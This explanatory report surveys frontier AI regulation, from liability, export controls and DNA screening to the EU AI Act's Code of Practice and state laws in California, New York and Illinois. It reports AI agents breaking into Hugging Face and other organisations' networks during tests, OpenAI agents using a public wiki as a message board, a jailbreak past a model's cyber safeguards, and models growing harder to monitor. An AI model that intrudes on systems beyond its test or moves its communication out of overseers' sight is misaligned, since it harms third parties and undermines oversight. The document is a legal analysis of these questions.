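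The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation* raises a similar objection to an idea it attributes to NVIDIA and IBM, that each field's regulator should handle AI in that field, such as aviation or medicine. That would leave nobody responsible for a model that can assist crimes in many fields at once, or for one that evades control. The group wanted a central regulator that would place stricter requirements on more capable models.

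The other half of the case is that later punishment can't undo an irreversible harm, which is also the argument for approving drugs before sale. This argument is strong for epidemics but much weaker for most uses of AI, where compensation works fairly well and a rule before release would delay useful products. It supports duties aimed at a few very large harms, but not a general code for models.

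Models are also hard to regulate. An essay in Fortune (2026) pointed out that an inspector who certifies a system before release can't know what it will do with a tool that hasn't been invented yet, and proposed continuous evaluation in real use instead. Developers connect models to each other and to other software, and the danger may come from the combination. They also revise models constantly, so a law has to define when a revised model counts as new. Training compute, which usually determines whether a law applies, is only a rough guide to any of this.

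### Rules for the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore proposed regulating the company. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They liken an AI developer to a bank rather than a drug maker, because it keeps changing and guarding its systems long after the first sale. Regulators can approve a drug itself because a tablet that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous if its manufacturer grows careless. They supervise the bank, rather than just its products, because those products can turn risky overnight if the bank's controls fail.

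Supervisors of a company can look at risks that aren't properties of any model. A foreign government might steal the design of a better training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might use a model in the financial markets alongside other models that no law covers. A rule on the release of a model would miss all of these. The company could also report regularly on any new capability it had found in whatever it was training, storing or selling, without arguments over what counts as a new model. This approach also avoids giving developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, as a law would if it applied only to models proven to have them.

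A company might try to avoid the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking, bankruptcy and employment law already have ways to look through such arrangements, and that the trick would be obvious among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. They find it harder to answer the concern that cheap models could become dangerous too. The law would not cover a firm that spends $50 million a year, however good its model was at designing pathogens. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate such models. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of frontier models, and warn that controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty.

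That concession shows that spending, like compute, is a proxy for danger. It is probably a more durable one, since the list of rich AI companies changes more slowly than the way they train models. But the proposal addresses only which companies a law should cover. Their duties could range from occasional disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo, and Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on which. They also mention a hybrid, in which a developer with a model above a compute threshold must follow rules that apply to the whole company. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed later that year, takes roughly this approach.

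### Computer-crime law and a model that acts unasked

Older laws still apply whatever new rules a country adopts, and supporters of use-based regulation rely on them the most. The main US law against cyberattacks is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which the legal news site Above the Law calls infamously broad. Under the Act, a gang leader who tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's network commits the same crime as one who breaks in himself. The Act may deter such people, and the police can sometimes arrest them before they finish the attack.

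It is much less clear how the Act applies when nobody ordered the intrusion. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, asked whether a company could be liable under the Act for what an autonomous agent does. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says a human who knowingly exploited a vulnerability to enter someone else's system would certainly have committed a crime. But the Act requires proof of intent, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes, and it is hard to say whose intent that would be when an agent acts on its own.

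A prosecutor can't charge the model, even if its plan looked deliberate. The engineer who started the test meant the model to attack a practice target, not a stranger's network. US courts generally attribute to a company what its employees did and intended, so if no employee intended the break-in, there is little to attribute. An old doctrine makes a person guilty of a crime committed through an innocent agent, such as a child sent to steal, but it also requires that the person wanted the crime done. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies much the same difficulty, because the Act would probably prohibit this conduct by a human, but no individual directed it.

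A second accident might be somewhat easier to prosecute than the first. Most ordinary criminal statutes require that defendants knew the facts that made their conduct criminal, according to an analysis in the online journal Just Security, and a company that repeated a test with the same weak barriers could hardly claim it didn't know what might happen. But awareness of a risk usually amounts only to recklessness, and the Act's break-in offences require intentional entry, so a careless laboratory might still escape conviction. The Act can punish deliberate attackers, but it doesn't require anyone to isolate a test, secure a model's weights or report an escape.

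### Screening DNA orders

Screening does more to prevent harm. Before shipping an order, a company that makes custom DNA can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. If the order looks dangerous, its staff can ask questions or refuse. This works even if the buyer learned everything from books rather than an AI model.

The law behind it is patchy. California's AB 1864, which requires such checks, became law only on 30 September 2026. The duty probably doesn't apply yet, because statutes from California's regular session normally take effect on the following 1 January. A 2024 federal framework told recipients of federal research funds to buy only from suppliers that screen. It never covered private buyers without grants, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

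Screening also has technical limits. The software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, and a careful buyer might evade it by splitting an order among suppliers or disguising the sequence. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI design tools could rewrite the genes for known toxins so that screening programs missed many of them, although updates then closed most of the gap. Screening also does not address nerve agents, cyberattacks or a model that evades control.

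### Negligence and product liability

Civil liability can apply to companies that never meant any harm. In a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a foreseeable injury. Suits over runaway agents would most likely depend on this test, according to the Independent Tribune, and each new incident could make the next one easier to call foreseeable. This gives developers a reason to take care now, and their insurers may give them another, so liability can help prevent harm as well as compensate for it.

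The basic rules are in force, and legislators have been adapting them. Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, points to California's AB 316, which has applied since January 2026. It prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously, though the defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability. For civil claims in California, this removes much of the difficulty that the computer-crime statute leaves unresolved.

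Product liability can be stricter, because in principle the victim has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the injury. Whether software is a "product" remains disputed in the United States, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the maker of a companion chatbot. A 2024 EU directive expressly counts software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

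The International Center for Law & Economics, which opposes strict liability for most AI, would rather let courts weigh the benefits and drawbacks in each case. That would spare many useful products, but a developer would find out what counted as reasonable only after somebody had been hurt, perhaps years after. Kaminski's *The Developing Law of AI* describes other difficulties that courts have with AI. The harm can occur on a large scale, causation is hard to prove, and the harm may still lie in the future. Kaminski sees problems with regulation too, since it brings known flaws from other fields and rests on the assumption that people should build the technology at all.

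If a chatbot coached a novice through making a biological weapon, the victims' families would find it hard to win a lawsuit against the company that developed it. They would need a record of the conversation and proof that the novice couldn't have got the same help from a library. The company would reply that the novice's crime broke the chain of causation. Even if the families won, the cost of an epidemic could exceed the company's assets. A company that can lose no more than its assets has too little reason to guard against a harm ten times as large. Frontier law could make these claims a little easier, because a court could compare a developer's conduct with its published safety plan.

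### Export controls and the eighteen-day shutdown

In June 2026 the US government took two frontier models away from their users with only a letter, using an older law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act requires companies to get a licence to send certain goods and technology abroad, and revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The Commerce Department can also privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department had done so fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

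On 12 June Anthropic received such a letter about its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, the company needed a licence to give access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

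The government was concerned about a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, all of which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also complained that it had received only verbal evidence. The procedure did not require the government to publish its evidence or let an independent tester examine it, so outsiders had no good way to tell who was right.

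Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners, for Mythos 5 only. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was meanwhile limiting its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models but kept the right to reimpose it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the directive. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never ruled on whether the directive was lawful.

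Giving customers access to a model may well not count as releasing its technology. Rozenshtein distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on its outputs and on access to it. The weights are plainly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer types a question, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign staff, perhaps including people it needed to repair the flaw. Some outputs may be technology as well. Another analysis in Just Security argues that a schematic for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. But the June letter covered access itself, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange of prompts and answers as a release of the model's technology, because the user never sees the weights or the code.

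The government's best reply is that a rival with enough of the model's answers can reproduce some of its abilities, a process called distillation. But the export rules don't treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can recover its source code with a lot of work. The Commerce Department also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the government lacked that power.

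Commerce's latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts exports of advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to export these chips if it knows they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This lets Commerce control remote computing through hardware sales without classifying remote access itself as an export. The rule is meant to stop customers getting round the existing limits on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It also formally removed model weights from the control list, where the Biden administration had put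 them in January 2025. The Trump administration had declined to enforce that entry since May 2025. China, by contrast, proposed controls on some AI models in October.

Export controls can quickly cut off access to an AI model before anyone is harmed, but they restrict only foreigners, and Americans could also cause a catastrophe. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American extremist could have kept using Fable throughout June. The company's American staff were still allowed to use both models internally, where a loss of control could begin. An export ban also can't recall weights that someone has already published. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States could regulate it better at home.

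The episode also weakens the argument that a country keeps power dispersed by declining to regulate models. In June 2026 the United States had no statute for licensing them, yet one cabinet secretary withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people by confidential letter, without a published safety standard. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process, and Rozenshtein wants Congress to write such a statute. Instead, an executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to work with officials before a release. After the secretary's directive, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked in *License to model* (2026) how voluntary that review was.

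## What the EU AI Act requires of the most capable models

When the US Commerce Department cut off Fable and Mythos by letter in June 2026, the European Union already had a statute, the AI Act, setting out what developers of the most capable models must do. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises those developers, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. The Act is also brief about dangerous capabilities, and much of the detail people attribute to it comes from a voluntary code.

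### A law on uses, with a law on models added

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law on specific uses of AI. The proposal banned a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and set quality controls for "high-risk" systems in listed fields, including recruitment, education, credit and policing. General-purpose models were not in that draft, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Legislators added them as generative AI spread. The final Act, in force since August 2024, keeps the rules on uses and adds a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

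The Act's rules on high-risk uses would not, on their own, cover a chatbot that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on the purpose its provider intends for it, and a general assistant has no purpose on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes safety components of the electricity supply, so it covers software that helps to run a power grid, but not a model that could help someone attack one. If a bank used the chatbot to decide on loans, that use would be high-risk and the companies involved would need human oversight and proper records, but the chatbot would still give the same advice on pathogens.

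### Which models have extra duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains. Providers have further duties if their model has "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the EU's doesn't set a minimum number of deaths or dollar amount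 of damage.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. This is a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run that size at tens of millions of euros.

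A developer can estimate the figure by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, then multiplying by six. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. Under the Act's recitals, computing used for later fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data also counts.

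The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs months ahead, the notice will often be due before training ends. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission must keep a public list of the models that do pose systemic risk.

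The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's training data, number of users, autonomy and access to tools, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the rules. This power, which SB 1047 did not include, partly addresses Newsom's objection that a small model might be just as dangerous as a big one. However, the smaller model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A specialised model that was excellent at designing viruses and poor at everything else might not even count as general-purpose.

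The experts who led the drafting of the voluntary code worried instead that the threshold would soon cover too many models. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties, while some estimates pointed to hundreds of models above 10^25 within a few years. They wanted the Commission to consider raising the threshold, adding capability tests and giving providers a quicker way to contest the presumption. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but it was still 10^25 in the official text of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces.

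Raising the threshold would let a small office concentrate on the most capable models, but it could also free models that are still dangerous from their extra duties. The Act's definition compares each model with the best of its day, so a model that can help someone make a known pathogen could lose those duties once competitors train larger models, even though it is as dangerous as before.

### The four duties in Article 55

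A provider of a model with systemic risk must first evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things. This requirement covers the weapons chatbot, because a competent evaluation would have to test for the ability to help with weapons, which the deepfake and watermark laws don't address.

The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, without which evaluation would achieve little. These risks may come from the "development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model, according to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*. The provider must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, since a thief who copies the weights can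 remove the safeguards.

Like the training summary requirement, these duties apply from August 2025 for new models and August 2027 for older ones. The Act exempts many open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their model has systemic risk (Steptoe, *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models*, 2024).

Article 55 doesn't specify how much help with a weapon is too much, how many days "undue delay" means, or whether anyone outside the company must do the testing. A developer reading only the Act would struggle to tell what adequate mitigation looks like. Providers don't need official permission to release a model, but the Commission can step in afterwards, with powers that include fines and withdrawal of the model.

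### Guidelines that explain the Act

The Commission adopted guidelines on 18 July 2025 to clarify who has to comply, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Act says only that a general-purpose model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the guidelines, a model probably qualifies if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 operations, a figure that many summaries mistakenly attribute to the Act. A model that meets both conditions may still not qualify if it does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech.

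The guidelines also say that, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A modification that used little computing to strip out safeguards would fall far below that threshold.

The guidelines do not bind courts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. In practice, a company that ignores them would be relying on winning in court.

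### What the Code of Practice adds

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* appeared a week earlier. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is meant only for providers of models with systemic risk and turns the general duties of Article 55 into a procedure. Following this procedure helps a company show that it complies with the Act but does not conclusively prove it.

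Signatories must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model might make an attack or accident easier to cause, or more severe.
- **Loss of control.** People might no longer be able to direct, modify or shut down the model reliably.
- **Cyber offence.** The model might enable large and sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
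- **Harmful manipulation.** The model might help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. California's SB 53 covers similar risks to the first three, but not manipulation. The Code's cyber category is wider than SB 53's because it includes helping human attackers, which is probably the more common danger.

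#### The framework and the model report

A signatory first writes a company-wide safety and security framework. In it, the company divides each main risk into tiers, lists the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The company also explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model and at least two weeks before the model's release, then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

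During development, the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as when training compute reaches a certain amount. Before release, it has to complete a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. A signatory promises to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

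That promise resembles SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, and it matters more than any of the paperwork. But it is in the Code rather than the Act, and the company writes the test its own model must pass. The AI Office can see the company's reasoning and challenge it, but it is unclear whether the office would do so in the few days before a commercially important launch.

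The company records its reasoning about each model in a model report, which covers the risks, safeguards and evaluation results. It should send the report to the AI Office by the time of release, though a company acting in good faith may send an interim version and complete it within 15 business days. The full report can therefore arrive after the public has started using the model.

Signatories must also decide who inside the company is responsible for managing these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the risk management system works. It includes a checklist for assigning them. The Code requires companies to give the people in these roles money, computing power and access to information, because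 a safety team without them can't do much about a risky launch.

#### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

The Act lets companies test their own models. The Code also requires them to give qualified, independent outsiders adequate access to evaluate those models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), this access can include the model's internal calculations and written reasoning, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards. That version is useful because testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of viruses if it refuses every question about them. But the Code doesn't precisely define adequate access, and evaluators commonly get limited information and little time.

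A company can skip outside evaluation if it has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It can also skip outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the exception for safer models with three models that Anthropic might release together. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe and puts similar safeguards on the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, it need not repeat all the work for those two. This is sensible for a smaller version of the same model, but it would be riskier for a new model that scores about the same on standard tests yet has learned something the tests don't measure.

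#### Reporting deadlines

For reporting incidents, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with a deadline in days, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
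| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has longer to report a death than a computer breach, probably because a breach can still be spreading, while the link between a death and a chatbot may take time to establish. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a company must report damage to infrastructure even if it only reasonably suspects the model played a role. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

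Samwald, Bengio and their co-drafters also wanted companies to start keeping records before an incident occurs, because the information that explains it is often scattered and easily overwritten. To encourage candour, the Code says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that matters for catastrophic risks. Meta had signed nothing by the end of July 2026. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, had argued a year earlier that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

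Meta still has all four duties of Article 55. Under the Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider outside the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The guidelines suggest that the company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. A non-signatory could, for instance, use its own staff for all the testing if it persuaded the Commission that this was just as good.

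The Code isn't quite optional, since the Commission now measures every company against it. But a company that breaks a promise in the Code doesn't automatically break the law. The Commission would have to show that the company had also failed in a duty under the Act, and the company would have ample room to dispute what "adequate" and "state of the art" mean.

### Research, military use and unreleased models

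The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model has a matching exception for research and prototyping before release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. A company that never offered a model in the EU, alone or inside a product, could argue that it had no duties under the Act, whatever the model could do.

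Other passages, however, suggest that the obligations also apply to models that are not on sale. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and the Act's recitals state that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run, and the Code covers models that a signatory is developing or using as well as those it sells.

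One way to reconcile these passages is to read the duties as covering the development of any model that the company later releases in the EU. A provider then couldn't ignore the theft of its weights during training just because the launch was a month away. This reading fits the notification rule, which can also apply before training ends. But the reading excludes a model that the company uses only internally and may never release, even if staff use it every day to write code.

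*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times found that the Act generally exempts testing before release, and that this made enforcement over the Hugging Face break-in unclear. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) still described it as unresolved whether the Act covers models that escape a test.

The Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public is still subject to the Act if it also sells the model to an army. But the Act doesn't cover the army's own use of a system built for it, however dangerous, because EU member states kept responsibility for national security.

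### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 in listed fields such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that have their own safety rules. The Omnibus also added the ban on nudification apps and gave companies with older systems until December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output.

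The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for models with systemic risk, though reports that the EU has "delayed the AI Act" could easily suggest that it did. The Commission's consolidated text marks every passage the Omnibus amended and shows no change to Article 51. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, also notes that the rules on models already apply, unlike those on high-risk uses.

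As a result, the Act's rules for models, which were added later, now apply before most of its original core. A company selling a CV-screening tool has until December 2027 to meet most of its duties, while the developer of the model inside the tool already has to test for weapons risks and report serious incidents. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger role in supervising finished products. According to the European Commission, the office now enforces the rules for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

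### The AI Office since August 2026

Before August 2026, the Commission could examine companies' models only if the companies agreed. In the spring, OpenAI offered it access to a new model. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, about the risks of Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said the EU would make sure it got access if needed once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By 10 September, ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports. It is unclear whether the new powers contributed to this testing.

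The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent out requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes additional questions that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer about their Article 55 duties. Most of the requests went to companies that weren't already in informal contact with the office. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among the recipients.

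Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their models' break-ins before the news became public. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report on another episode, in which its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission's spokesman would not say when the report had arrived. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Without the report's date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay".

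*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for more information in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These are good questions that no use-specific law would have entitled a regulator to ask. By early December, however, the Commission did not appear to have fined any model provider or ordered one to change or withdraw a model.

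Several critics want enforcement to move faster. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said it was "not on the level" he would like. The Future Society and two other organisations wrote to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to develop the ability to check these claims independently, including how much compute a company used or how a model scored in an evaluation.

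The office gets help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford. Employees can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites complaints from companies that build products on someone else's model. A startup that notices a dangerous flaw in a model it has licensed can tell the regulator, though it may hesitate to complain about its most important supplier.

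The office is small. Soares put its staff at 145 in July 2026, including 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, or about one safety specialist for each company that received an information request in August. The Code's drafters had recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone. They also suggested copying Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruits from the leading laboratories by offering unusually high pay for a government body. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts across the whole office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

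## What California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers

The United States has no federal statute like the EU's chapter on general-purpose models, but three states have frontier laws, and many of their paragraphs are identical. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

New York deliberately brought its law close to California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and an amending act of March 2026 replaced the original rules with a near copy of California's. Illinois followed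 in July, using what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". Similar bills were pending in Michigan and Massachusetts in June, according to CSIS. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey of enacted frontier laws published on 22 October, still covered only California, New York and Illinois.

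### Frontier developers and large frontier developers

Under all three laws, a company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. Computing used for later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Assuming six operations per weight for each training token, a model with a trillion weights would exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

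A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich corporate group from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But a start-up with billions in investment and little revenue could train a model as capable as anyone's without counting as "large".

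The table separates the two groups, which summaries of these laws often combine. It uses the statutory texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Duty | Who has it | California (since January 2026) | New York (from January 2027) | Illinois (from January 2027 unless stated) |
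|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model at release | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Not retaliate against safety staff who report a danger | All frontier developers | Yes | No | Yes |
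| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers only | Yes | Yes | From January 2028 |
| Summarise risk assessments at release | Large developers only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal channel | Large developers only | Yes | No | Yes |
| File an ownership statement and help pay for the regulator | Large developers only | No | Yes | Yes |
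| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large developers only | No | No | From January 2028 |

So the start-up would have to report an incident but would not have to publish a plan for preventing one. The main fines in all three laws also apply only to large developers, so the states would have few ways to enforce the start-up's duties.

### A framework that the developer writes and must follow

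The central duty of a large developer is to publish a safety framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The statutes list ten topics the framework must cover. The developer must explain how it decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, its use of outside assessors, its response to incidents, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight.

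None of the laws sets a standard that the framework has to meet. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, which might make a vague framework harder to defend. Developers still choose their own danger thresholds and safeguards, but a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't comply with the framework it has published.

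Suppose a large developer has built a chatbot that can coach a novice through making a biological weapon. If the developer's framework says it will not release such a model without effective safeguards, releasing the chatbot without them is a violation, and the state can sue before anyone is hurt. None of the deepfake, health-care or watermark laws would allow such a suit. If the framework promises only to "consider appropriate mitigations", the developer could probably release the chatbot lawfully as long as it considered some. The developer therefore has a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

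A company can also change its promises. It must review the framework at least once a year, and it has 30 days to publish any material change with a justification. The statutes do not explicitly require a change to be public before it takes effect. A developer under pressure from a competitor could apparently loosen a commitment, release a model under the new version and publish its justification up to 30 days later. Having to justify the change publicly may still make a company reconsider.

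### What a developer publishes at release

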